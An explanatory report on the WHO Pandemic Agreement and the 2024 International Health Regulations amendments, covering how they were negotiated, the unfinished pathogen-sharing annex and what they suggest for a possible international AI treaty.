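# The WHO Pandemic Agreement and the 2024 International Health Regulations amendments as models for an AI treaty

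## What are the pandemic accords, and why are they compared with an AI treaty?

The pandemic accords are two legal instruments that governments negotiated after COVID-19 through the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health. One is a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on health threats that cross borders. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, and they are in force for most of the world. The other is a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. It is not in force, and governments cannot sign it yet because one annex is unfinished.

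People who want an international treaty on artificial intelligence, or a world body for AI modeled on WHO, cite the accords, as do people who doubt that such a treaty would achieve much. WHO makes law in two quite different ways, and understanding them helps in judging between these views.

### WHO's two kinds of law

Under Article 19 of WHO's constitution, the Assembly can adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote or by consensus. These treaties are opt-in, so each one binds a state only once that state decides to join under its own constitutional procedure. The Assembly has used Article 19 only twice. It first adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, on 21 May 2003, and that treaty entered into force on 27 February 2005, according to WHO. The second was the Pandemic Agreement. Habibi and Phelan (2025) point out in *Building the Ship while Sailing* that binding duties are rare in global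 health and rarer still under WHO.

Article 21 lets the Assembly adopt regulations on a short list of technical subjects, including the international spread of disease. After the Assembly adopts a text, WHO's Director-General notifies every state, and the text binds each state that does not object by a deadline. For amendments to the IHR, the deadline is now ten months after the notification, and the amendments take effect after twelve. (Until the Assembly shortened them in 2022, the periods were eighteen and twenty-four months.) The 2024 amendments followed this timetable. The Director-General sent the notification on 19 September 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. WHO's rules did not require a vote in any parliament, though seven governments said they objected because they needed one.

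An opt-out rule binds every state that doesn't object, which makes it attractive to those who want new rules quickly. But it works only because states agreed to this method when they joined WHO. No organisation has a comparable mandate for AI, so a first AI treaty would almost certainly have to use the slower process of asking states to opt in.

### The International Health Regulations

The IHR grew out of sanitary regulations from 1951 and got their present name in 1969. The Assembly rewrote them after the 2003 SARS outbreak, and the 2005 version covers any event that could spread disease internationally, whatever its origin. According to WHO's online overview, *International Health Regulations*, they bind 196 countries, including all 194 WHO members. Palestine became the 197th in December 2025.

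The core of the IHR is a duty to report. A government that finds an unusual outbreak assesses it with a decision chart in an annex to the regulations. If the event may amount to an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment, through an office that every country must keep reachable at all times. WHO can also pick up reports from informal sources and ask the government to verify them, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government turns down WHO's offer of help, WHO can share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough.

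None of this works in a country that cannot detect an outbreak, so the IHR also require minimum national capacities to detect, assess, report and respond to health threats. States had five years to build them, with a possible two-year extension and, in exceptional cases, a second one.

Under the IHR, the WHO Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. This is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General decides after consulting the government concerned and taking advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The government cannot veto the declaration, and if it still disagrees with the Director-General after 48 hours, the process continues without its consent. After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary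 recommendations, which the IHR define as non-binding advice.

### The two instruments

The 2024 amendments keep this structure, and their most visible addition is a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. Even an opt-out rule can leave countries under different versions of the law. When the amendments took effect in September 2025, they applied to 182 of the 196 countries. Eleven, including the United States, had rejected them. For Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, the amendments were due to take effect a year later because those states had earlier refused the shorter deadlines.

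The Pandemic Agreement is wider in scope. Its 35 articles cover subjects including outbreak prevention, the protection of health workers, research, local manufacture of medicines, supply chains and finance. The text explicitly denies WHO any authority to change national law or to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates (WHO, 2025). The agreement still lacks its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), under which countries would share pathogen samples and data and get a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Negotiators were due to deliver the annex to the May 2026 Assembly but did not. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), a notice of 13 November, gives May 2027 as the new target.

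### From adoption to entry into force

An opt-in treaty such as the Pandemic Agreement binds only the countries that choose to join it, so adoption does not by itself make it law.

Negotiators settled the text on 16 April 2025. A committee of the Assembly then approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement is adopted*. Adoption fixed the wording of the main text but did not bind any state. The adopting resolution recognises each state's sovereign right to consider the Agreement under its own constitution.

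Next, a government signs the treaty, which expresses political approval and raises an expectation that it will join. *WHO Outlines Long Road Ahead Before Pandemic Agreement Comes into Force*, in Health Policy Watch, explains that the treaty does not yet bind a government that has signed, though the government should not act to undermine it in the meantime. Under Article 31, nobody may sign the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly has adopted the PABS annex. Health Policy Watch also reports that WHO expects member states to say within 18 months of adoption whether they intend to accept the Agreement. Counted from May 2025, that period ended on 20 November 2026, when the Agreement was still not open for signature.

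States become bound by the Agreement through ratification. Each state approves the treaty under its own law and deposits a document confirming this with the Secretary-General of the United Nations. The Agreement enters into force thirty days after the sixtieth deposit, but only for those sixty states. A state that ratifies later becomes a party thirty days after its own deposit. The parties hold their first joint conference within a year of entry into force. A party can give notice of withdrawal once the Agreement has been in force for it for two years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice.

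The tobacco convention entered into force 21 months after its adoption. The Pandemic Agreement was adopted more than 18 months ago and is not yet open for signature. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, the first signature will come at least two years after the Agreement's adoption, and sixty ratifications must follow before it enters into force. In the meantime, the adopting resolution urges states to follow the relevant parts of the Agreement voluntarily if the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency.

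### Why the comparison with AI arises

The most obvious reason for the comparison is that harm from both pandemics and AI can cross borders. When talks on the annex resumed in November 2026, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates that a pathogen threat anywhere can become a threat everywhere, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. Similarly, people in any country can use a powerful AI model over the internet or, if its files leak, run it themselves, so the government of the country that made it cannot contain the harm alone. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases,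 and must now do the same for AI.

A less obvious and probably more useful similarity is that the party that has to give the warning has a reason to keep quiet. A government that reports an outbreak early helps everyone else but may lose trade and travel. An AI company that reports a dangerous capability or a serious accident may lose a product launch, some customers or its lead over a rival. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes, already addresses this problem. It gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and it states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. These rules resemble the 24-hour rule of the IHR, but the reports go to European regulators,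 and AI has no counterpart of WHO to warn the rest of the world. Some proposals would fill that gap. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, calls for cross-border reporting on high-risk models and cites the IHR Emergency Committee as a precedent for rapid response.

Protection from blame may not be enough to get people to share. In the talks on the annex, poorer countries have insisted on getting something in return for the pathogens they hand over. Cullinan quotes Pakistan's delegate as saying that "countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." An AI treaty that depends on disclosure would face the same demand from companies as well as states.

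The accords are also compared with an AI treaty because they are recent. Writers on AI governance have borrowed from many institutions, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists civil aviation, climate science, particle physics, health partnerships and arms control among their sources. Most of the best-known examples are decades old. The accords are among the newest attempts to write global rules for a catastrophic risk, so they are evidence of what governments will agree to now, amid current rivalries and distrust of international bodies. The United Nations has so far produced milder measures on AI. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, lists a Global Digital Compact, which all 193 member states adopted in 2024, and a scientific panel and a regular governance dialogue, which the General Assembly set up in 2025. None of these is a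 treaty. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, want urgent legal work to go further.

Companies compete to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and states hope to gain power from it, whereas nobody creates a natural pandemic for profit or military advantage. Laboratory accidents and biological weapons complicate this contrast, and the IHR cover outbreaks of any origin, but ordinarily every government wants the pathogen gone. Financial conflicts arise later, over who pays for the response and who gets the vaccines. With frontier AI, the danger comes from the same thing that companies and states want. A treaty restraining it would therefore require them to give up something they want, which the Pandemic Agreement hardly does.

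The size of the difference depends partly on the companies, whose position has been changing. For years the leading developers tended to ask for quick regulation that would not slow them down. By September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic was calling on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, said they backed the idea, though Stokel-Walker notes that they did not go as far as helping to work out the details. The pandemic talks also had plenty of support in principle.

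Another difference is that governments began work on the Pandemic Agreement in 2021, after COVID-19 had killed many people, whereas advocates of an AI treaty want one before any comparable disaster. They therefore lack that source of urgency, but the pandemic negotiations give little reason to think that a disaster is enough to produce agreement.

Observers draw opposite lessons from that record. Habibi and Phelan report that some saw the adoption of a binding text in 2025 as proof that states can still cooperate. Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) suggested that the effort might become a "cautionary tale" about national self-interest, rivalry between powers and the fatigue that follows a crisis. David Manheim, who followed the talks for five years, is even harsher about the result. In *What exactly would an international AI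 treaty say*, he blames the lack of an agreed aim, but he thinks a treaty against unsafe superintelligence could avoid that problem because its advocates know what they want to stop. Governments may not share that aim. It therefore remains unclear whether the pandemic accords are a model for an AI treaty, a warning against one, or neither.

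## Why is the Pandemic Agreement still not in force?

The Pandemic Agreement is not in force because its negotiators agreed that nobody could sign it until the PABS annex was ready. The annex was the part they disagreed on most, and they postponed it to reach a deal in April 2025. Governments have since missed one deadline for the annex, and had earlier missed one for the Agreement itself.

### From the leaders' call to adoption

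In March 2021, 26 world leaders joined WHO's Director-General in calling for a new treaty on pandemics. According to *Trade-Offs in the International Legal Regime* (Eccleston-Turner, Burci and Wenham, 2026), governments had no common idea of what the treaty should achieve and split mostly between rich and poor countries. Poorer countries had seen richer ones buy up the first COVID-19 vaccines and wanted binding rules on sharing such products fairly. Richer countries wanted more prevention and closer surveillance, so that fewer animal diseases would reach people and spread.

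At a special session from 29 November to 1 December 2021, the World Health Assembly created an Intergovernmental Negotiating Body, open to all WHO members, to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The Assembly did not decide whether the result would be a treaty or another kind of instrument. It gave the body until its May 2024 meeting to finish.

It missed that date. A draft that WHO issued on 24 May 2024 opens with a note that the negotiators had not reached consensus. The draft marks which passages had initial agreement, where views were converging, and which wording was disputed. Even the passages with initial agreement were provisional, because the talks ran on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The Assembly gave the negotiators up to another year. At the same meeting it adopted the IHR amendments, which a separate group had negotiated in parallel.

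*Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, a briefing series from the Geneva Graduate Institute, describes how the talks ended (Greenup, Morich and colleagues, 2025). A round in February 2025 made slow progress on a new text from the Bureau, the six officials who steered the negotiations. The last scheduled round began on 7 April and ran into the early hours every night. Negotiators first settled the outline of the PABS system, including the share of production that manufacturers would set aside, and then the articles on prevention. On the final day they worked for 24 hours and stopped at about nine on Saturday morning, with only technology transfer unresolved. They met again the following Tuesday and agreed the whole text at 1:57 a.m. on Wednesday, 16 April.

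Approval in May was expected to be a formality, but Slovakia called for a vote in committee. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, said that the Agreement violated the sovereignty of member states. In the vote, 124 countries were in favor, 11 abstained, and none, including Slovakia, voted against. Other countries were absent or had lost their vote because they owed WHO money. The full Assembly adopted the Agreement on 20 May 2025.

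### How the duties softened

Negotiators reached agreement on 16 April partly by weakening what earlier drafts would have required. For example, the articles on prevention include One Health, an approach that treats the health of people, animals and the environment together. Early drafts called for stringent national plans and specific duties on risks such as the spread of animal diseases to people, as Greenup and colleagues recount. From mid-2023, negotiators added flexibility clauses and softer wording that left more to each government's discretion. In the version that the Assembly adopted, each party must "progressively strengthen" prevention and surveillance, taking its national circumstances into account. It must also draw up prevention plans, but "subject to the availability of resources", so a government that does little can say that it lacked the money.

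The article on technology transfer changed more sharply. Making a vaccine takes manufacturing know-how as well as permission to use a patent, and during COVID-19 most large drug companies refused to share either. Developing countries wanted the treaty to let governments compel access to know-how, including trade secrets held abroad, when companies would not share it. Under the adopted text, governments instead only "encourage" manufacturers to share production information during a pandemic emergency. The text also replaces a proposed waiver of intellectual property rights with a promise to cooperate on temporary measures that states have already agreed to elsewhere.

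In the last hours of negotiations, the European Union, pressed by Germany, tried to define technology transfer as "voluntary and on mutually agreed terms". Developing countries objected because World Trade Organization rules already let a government override a patent to protect public health, and they feared that the word "voluntary" would undermine that right. Both sides could accept the compromise because it changed very little. It replaced the word with a footnote that defines "as mutually agreed" as "willingly undertaken" and leaves rights under other treaties unchanged.

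Habibi and Phelan note that most treaties lose ambition during negotiations, and that soft duties can still influence what governments do. The tobacco convention also has tentative language, yet a strong community of officials and campaigners grew up around it. But Eccleston-Turner and colleagues argue that as the Pandemic Agreement's other provisions for fairness weakened or disappeared, the PABS system became the only substantial one left, and governments became less willing to compromise on it. The concessions that allowed governments to reach the April deal probably made the annex harder to finish.

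### The exchange they postponed

Article 12 of the Agreement outlines the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system and leaves its working rules to the annex. The exchange begins when a country finds a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The country's laboratories have a physical sample and the genetic sequence, which anyone can copy and send as a computer file. Companies may need both the sample and the sequence to develop tests, drugs and vaccines.

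Negotiators broadly agree on how countries should share pathogens, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. A country would identify the pathogen, assess the risk and notify WHO. It would then make the sample and the sequence available through designated institutions. Each would carry a permanent identifier so that others could trace its use. Laboratories coordinated by WHO and databases it recognises would pass the samples and sequences on to researchers and companies. Governments have not agreed on whether any of these steps will be a legal duty.

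The treaty binds states, but most vaccine makers are private companies, so each manufacturer that takes part signs a contract with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, the manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests it is producing against the pathogen. It must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of WHO's share for sale to WHO at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products according to public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

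The 20% is a target. Article 12 sets no price for the part that WHO pays for, and allows flexibility on that part depending on the manufacturer's nature and capacity. The annex must also provide for annual payments, for benefits in an international emergency that has not become a pandemic, and for options such as training, joint research and licences for manufacturers in developing countries. Negotiators have yet to agree on the details of all of these.

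WHO already runs a smaller exchange of this kind for influenza, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, examine the contracts it has produced. The model contract offers vaccine makers options to donate at least 10% of production and to reserve at least another 10% at affordable prices, with some room to negotiate. Many of the signed contracts promise 10% of production in total, with 8% donated. Some terms are confidential. Some contracts release the company from its promises because of events beyond its control, and a few count pandemic influenza among those events, so the company could escape its duty in the situation the contract was written for.

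These contracts help explain why developing countries want standard terms in advance. But the influenza framework also supports the opposing worry that requiring contracts can delay urgent public health shipments of virus samples. Its rules required companies outside WHO's laboratory network to sign a contract before receiving samples, so WHO and its partners had to introduce an interim notice that lets laboratories send samples while contract talks continue.

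### Why each side wants its terms first

A pathogen gives a developing country bargaining power, most of which it loses once it shares the pathogen. COVID-19 made promises of later generosity hard to accept. In 2021 WHO's Director-General and other leaders told the G20 that high-income countries had administered 133 vaccine doses per 100 people, while low-income countries had administered four. Cullinan reports that in November 2026 Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, rejected "a system of access by design and benefit by convenience". The group wants "equal footing" instead, a phrase from Article 12.

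South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a brief from a think tank of developing-country governments, makes the same complaint about the Bureau's draft of 9 March 2026. The draft would have given states binding duties to share pathogens but no duties on sharing benefits. South Centre has a side in the dispute, but its objection is serious because states could enforce nothing if companies chose to stay outside the system.

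Richer countries worry instead that governments, which have sovereign rights over the pathogens found on their territory, could hold back samples in an emergency while lawyers argue over contracts, delaying vaccines for everyone. These countries also host most of the companies and research that the system depends on. They argue that rigid obligations would discourage investment and scientific collaboration, and they prefer commitments that manufacturers can adapt or decline. They also have a commercial interest in this position. Eccleston-Turner and colleagues describe the position as protectionist toward industry.

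Neither side could safely join the treaty before these terms were settled. A developing country might have accepted new surveillance duties and received little in return, and a country with a large drug industry might have accepted the 20% target without securing access to pathogens. This is probably why Article 31 requires the annex to be adopted before any country can sign. The annex is also an integral part of the treaty (Third World Network, 2025), so countries that signed earlier would have been signing a text that did not yet exist. Once the Assembly adopts the annex, it will set the dates for signature, and sixty states must then ratify the treaty for it to enter into force.

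The arrangement protects both sides, but Greenup and colleagues call it unusual and point out that the adopting resolution contains no fallback if the annex talks fail. Governments also can't start sharing pathogens now and settle the benefits later, because Article 12 requires every element of the PABS system to come into operation at the same time. They could still leave some of the finer rules to the conference that the treaty's parties will hold after it enters into force.

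### The annex talks, July 2025 to November 2026

A new Intergovernmental Working Group, again open to all WHO members, first met in July 2025 and had until May 2026 to finish its work. By August it had 17 proposals reflecting the views of about 100 countries. The Bureau produced a seven-page draft in October. At meetings in November and December, delegations put back wording they thought the Bureau had left out, and the draft grew to 37 pages. In January 2026, with 12 negotiating days left, the working group made some progress on defining a pathogen with pandemic potential but little on anything else, according to Morich and colleagues.

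The final session before the deadline, held from 27 April to 1 May 2026, ended without an annex, and WHO (2026) announced that governments would ask the Assembly for more time. The Assembly extended the talks until May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026 if negotiators finished sooner. It also told negotiators to develop legally binding contracts, which developing countries had been demanding.

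At that point the draft contained almost no green text. In Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* (2026), Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute argues that this understates the progress. Delegates had learned how genetic databases and vaccine development work, had largely accepted the idea of permanent identifiers, and had begun to offer compromises instead of defending their first positions. The later rounds partly support her view, since the points of agreement became more specific, but none produced an agreed annex.

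The July round ran from the 6th to the 17th and focused on contracts. According to the Third World Network, governments increasingly accepted that the system should identify its users and bind them by contract. They still had to decide which contracts to require, who should sign them and when. The Africa Group proposed a "federated model", in which samples and data stay with the country or region that collected them. A manufacturer would sign an access agreement there and a separate contract on benefits with WHO.

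Before the September round, the EU negotiator Americo Zampetti warned that polarisation over access to pathogens could derail the whole Agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). At the opening on 14 September, nearly every regional bloc that spoke stressed the importance of contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). By the end of the round on 18 September, negotiators had accepted that the annex should identify dangerous pathogens both by a list and by a risk assessment for new ones. They had informally discussed how to draw up the list and what criteria to apply, but had not yet taken up the clauses that will set these out.

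Informal meetings followed in October, and the ninth formal round ran from 2 to 13 November. At the start of the round, Anne-Claire Amprou of France, who had co-chaired the final stage of the talks on the main Agreement, was proposed as a new co-chair. Tedros told the delegates that they did not need to design a perfect system for all time. The round ended without an annex but with a renewed commitment to the May 2027 deadline.

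The table sets out the main disputes as Ramakrishnan, Health Policy Watch and Morich and colleagues describe them at various points in 2026.

| Clause | One position | Opposing position |
|---|---|---|
| Which pathogens the annex covers | Most developed countries want an open definition that the list and criteria do not exhaust | Many developing countries want a closed one, so that the scope is certain |
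| When a country must notify WHO | Many countries, especially developed ones, want notice within 24 hours of identification | Others want to assess the risk first, for example when scientists find a virus in remote wildlife |
| Benefits before a pandemic emergency | Some developed countries want access to the pathogens without a commitment to supply products at this stage | Developing countries want products during international emergencies and early outbreaks too |
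| Access to sequence data | High-income countries favor open databases | Others want users to register and accept terms |
| Payments by companies | Some countries want payments only to cover the cost of running the system | Others want payments linked to what products earn |
| Licences and technology transfer | High-income countries favor voluntary and flexible commitments | Developing countries want binding contracts that include them |

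Governments also disagree about how much authority an expert advisory group should have and to whom it should report.

The database dispute affects most of the others. If a company can download a sequence freely, it has less reason to sign a contract that commits a fifth of its output. Compulsory registration would give it a reason to sign, but it could slow research, and scientists already share data in different ways. During outbreaks in 2026, researchers based in Switzerland published a hantavirus sequence without restrictions, while researchers in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo published Ebola sequences with limits on their use. One compromise would let each country choose between open and registered databases.

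In the 2025 *Snapshot*, Adam Strobeyko suggests another option: checking for the use of sequences when a company applies for a patent, reports a clinical trial or seeks approval for a product, and collecting the benefits at that stage instead of controlling access to the data. His reason is that sequences sit in thousands of databases with millions of users, and tracing one from its origin to a finished vaccine is often impossible. This approach would protect open science, but developing countries would have to share first and trust the checks later, which they have been trying to avoid.

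### What caused the delay

The causes of the Pandemic Agreement's delay matter to anyone using the delay as evidence about an AI treaty, because an AI treaty might avoid some of them.

The oldest disagreement is over aims. Rich and poor countries wanted different treaties in 2021, and the same division was behind the disputes of 2026. It also led governments to link two subjects they could have settled separately, which delayed both. Developing countries thought that the proposed duties to monitor animals and the environment were expensive, came with no firm promise of help and might become an excuse to block their food exports. Because the EU cared most about those duties, developing countries withheld agreement on them to get better terms on PABS. The EU replied that if PABS needed its own annex, prevention should have one too, although Eccleston-Turner and colleagues doubt that it needed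 one in practice.

Money and technology made that disagreement harder to resolve. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend some intellectual property rules during the pandemic. Its members took almost two years to reach a decision, which covered vaccines but not treatments and did not deal with manufacturing know-how. A voluntary WHO pool for sharing COVID-19 technology also failed to attract the vaccine manufacturers. Developing countries sought in the treaty talks what they had failed to get elsewhere, but the companies that owned the technology had no more reason to give it up than before. In the annex talks, negotiators have barely discussed who will pay to run the new system. Habibi and Phelan suspect that a lack of resources may hinder the Agreement more than any weakness in the law.

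The Assembly could have adopted the treaty by a two-thirds vote, but the negotiators worked by consensus, so in each of these disputes a few determined delegations could hold up a text that most others accepted. Voting would probably not have shortened the delay much, because a PABS system needs the countries where the manufacturers are, and those countries could have declined to join. If developing countries had outvoted the EU, they might have won a stronger annex that secured far fewer vaccines.

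Some of the delay came from the difficulty of the work. Diplomats had to master laboratory networks, sequence databases and contract law, and delegations were very unequal. Lia Tadesse Gebremedhin, a former Ethiopian health minister, recalls in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts while African countries might have one or two. The African countries coped by negotiating as a group of 47. In the same discussion, Amprou warns that long talks lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start. Still, these talks have not been unusually slow for WHO. The tobacco convention took nearly a decade to reach consensus, and even the non-binding influenza framework took more than four years.

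Changes of government only partly explain the delay. The United States left the talks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, but negotiators had already missed their first deadline eight months earlier. Some observers thought the American absence made the remaining delegations more constructive. The deadlock of May 2026 arose among countries still in the talks, without the United States. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, places the main division between developing countries (in the Africa Group and the Group for Equity) and industrialised countries, including the EU's members.

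The new American policy may do more harm from now on. The United States has been signing bilateral agreements under which countries receive health aid and must share pathogen samples and data with it. Fifteen countries had such deals by January 2026, and nearly three dozen by late April. Once a country has promised its samples to the United States, it has less to offer in the Geneva negotiations, and manufacturers that can get those samples through the United States have less reason to sign contracts with WHO.

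## What did the 2024 amendments change, and why were they finished first?

Governments completed the IHR amendments in the same week that their treaty negotiators missed their first deadline. In *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, Phelan and Gostin (2025), both lawyers who advised on the process, call the amendments the most significant reform of the regulations since 2005 but describe the result as incomplete. The amendments contain only a fraction of what governments had proposed, which is one reason they were finished first.

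### What changed

According to Health Policy Watch's *The World Has Won*, the IHR had only one level of international alarm when COVID-19 appeared and did not contain the word "pandemic". WHO's Director-General declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. When he began calling COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, the word had no legal effect under the IHR. Both WHO and its members were slow to respond, according to Think Global Health, an online health policy magazine.

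The amendments therefore add a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It is a public health emergency of international concern that results from a communicable disease and meets four conditions together:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several states.
- It is overwhelming the health systems of those states.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, which includes disruption to travel and trade.
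- It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action, involving whole governments and societies.

A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so the Director-General can act before hospitals are full. The Director-General follows the same procedure as for a public health emergency of international concern, then decides whether the event is also a pandemic emergency.

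The new "pandemic emergency" level adds little within the IHR. WHO's recommendations remain advisory, and its new duties on medical products begin at the lower level, a public health emergency of international concern. The larger legal consequences are in the Pandemic Agreement, which relies on the IHR procedure to trigger the supply of vaccines, drugs and tests to WHO. Until that agreement is in force, declaring a pandemic emergency mostly serves as a stronger warning.

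The amendments also require each state to name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it applies the regulations, and to change its laws if necessary. The 2005 version required only an office that could exchange messages with WHO at any hour, and that office did not need any influence over the ministries that run borders, schools or budgets. States must still have such an office, but one body can do both jobs. China, for example, gave both to its National Disease Control and Prevention Administration.

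The provisions on medical products respond to the unequal distribution of COVID-19 vaccines and give most of the work to WHO. During an international emergency, WHO must assess which products countries need and whether they can obtain and afford them, publish the results, and try to remove barriers to fair access. It must also help countries expand local production if they ask. If a government requests the technical file that a manufacturer gave WHO for approval of a product, WHO must share it within 30 days, but only if the manufacturer consents. States have weaker duties. They undertake, "subject to applicable law and available resources", to support WHO's work, encourage companies to help, and disclose relevant terms of their research contracts where appropriate. WHO already did much of this through its ordinary assistance programs, so the amendments probably give that work a firmer legal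 basis without adding many doses.

Governments had a similar dispute over money. Poorer countries wanted a new fund to help them carry out the regulations, and the United States and some other wealthy countries resisted, according to Think Global Health. Governments settled on a Coordinating Financial Mechanism under the World Health Assembly's authority. It will study where money is lacking, help countries find and apply for existing funds, and seek voluntary contributions. No state has to pay a fixed sum. The NUS Centre for International Law (2024), in Singapore, thought the changes could gradually improve national capacities but that it was too early to know. In the resolution adopting the amendments, the Assembly also allowed future pandemic instruments to use the mechanism, and the Pandemic Agreement does so.

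The 2005 version also lacked a regular forum for governments to discuss how well they were applying the rules, and the Assembly could spare only a few hours a year for this. The amendments create a committee of all the states parties, which will meet at least once every two years for this purpose, and a technical subcommittee to advise it. The text limits the committee to a "facilitative and consultative" role and rules out punishment.

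Smaller amendments add prevention to the capacities that every country must build. They also set common requirements for digital health certificates, which countries had issued in a confusing variety of forms during COVID-19. Equity and solidarity become guiding principles of the regulations, which may affect how lawyers interpret the specific duties, though it adds no new ones.

### What governments dropped or postponed

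Other proposals failed along with the fund. The United States and the European Union had wanted a committee with a stronger role in checking compliance, but governments preferred a more political model from WHO's African members. Governments also rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an international emergency but still call for advice from WHO. Algeria welcomed an early warning mechanism of this kind in its July 2025 letter on the amendments, although the adopted text contains none.

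Governments also failed to agree on tighter limits for travel restrictions. Under Article 43, a state may go further than WHO recommends, such as by closing its border, if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would work as well. Several proposals would have reduced this discretion. The only change adopted lets the Director-General help when an affected country asks for talks with the country that imposed the measure. Phelan and Gostin consider the lack of clearer travel rules a serious gap, because a government that expects others to close their borders has a reason to delay reporting an outbreak. This may be the most damaging omission, since the system depends on early reports.

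They list other missing subjects: access to medical products outside emergencies; the links between human, animal and environmental health; and the exchange of pathogens for a share of the benefits. The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement were already working on the last two.

### From 300 proposals to one text

The United States began the process in January 2022, when it submitted a broad package of amendments to the IHR while openly hostile to a new pandemic treaty. Forty other WHO members joined it in seeking revisions, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024).

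At the Assembly in May 2022, governments could agree only to shorten the deadlines for future amendments. They also set up a working group and invited proposals from every state, receiving more than 300. Ashley Bloomfield of New Zealand and Abdullah Asiri of Saudi Arabia chaired the group, which held eight formal sessions starting in November 2022, according to KFF, an American health policy organisation.

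The working group did not reach full consensus before the Assembly met in May 2024. The Third World Network reports that a drafting group continued the work during the Assembly, under the chairs of both the IHR talks and the treaty talks. Phelan and Gostin write that negotiations were close to collapse when the Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June, its final day.

The late finish gave a procedural argument to anyone who already suspected WHO of hurrying governments into new obligations. The IHR require the Director-General to send proposed amendments to every state at least four months before the Assembly that considers them. Governments had seen the original proposals long before, but they could not have had the final compromise for four months, because delegates were still writing it that week. Slovakia had complained in November 2023 that the working group was seeking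 an exemption from this rule.

The ten-month objection period ran from the Director-General's notification in September 2024, not from adoption, and ended on 19 July 2025. The amendments took effect two months later, three years and eight months after the United States proposed its package.

### The opt-out rule in operation

A state that did not object became bound when the amendments took effect. The European Union cites Article 22 of WHO's constitution as the source of this rule. A late objection has no legal effect.

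A state that rejected the amendments remains bound by the version of the IHR it had previously accepted. It can withdraw its rejection at any time, and the amendments then bind it as soon as the Director-General receives its notice.

A state can try to accept the amendments without some part of them by making a reservation, and the IHR treat a partial rejection as a reservation too. The reservation must be compatible with the purpose of the regulations. Other states have three months to object, and if fewer than a third of them do, the amendments take effect for the state subject to its reservation. If at least a third object, the Director-General asks the state to consider withdrawing the reservation. If the state refuses, the dispute goes to the Assembly, which can reject the reservation by majority vote as incompatible with the regulations' purpose. The amendments then do not bind the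 state until it withdraws the reservation. This procedure does limit states' ability to accept only the parts they want, but a third of the parties is about 65 governments, and that many would seldom object.

States that accept the amendments but cannot change their laws in time can also declare what remains to be done and take up to a year after entry into force to do it.

WHO publishes each state's letters in the appendices to the regulations. The table follows that record as of 19 September 2025.

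| Response to the 2024 amendments | States | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, citing unfinished parliamentary or other domestic procedures | Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Netherlands, Philippines | The earlier version applies until the state withdraws its rejection |
| Rejected without citing such procedures | Argentina, Israel, Italy, United States | The earlier version applies until the state withdraws its rejection |
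| Accepted with reservations | Holy See, Switzerland | The amendments apply, apart from the reserved points, if the reservations stand |
| Declared or requested more time to adjust national law | Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta, South Africa | The amendments apply, with up to a further year for the adjustments |
| Still under the older, longer deadlines | Iran, New Zealand, Slovakia | The state had until 19 March 2026 to object, and otherwise the amendments were due to apply from 19 September 2026 |

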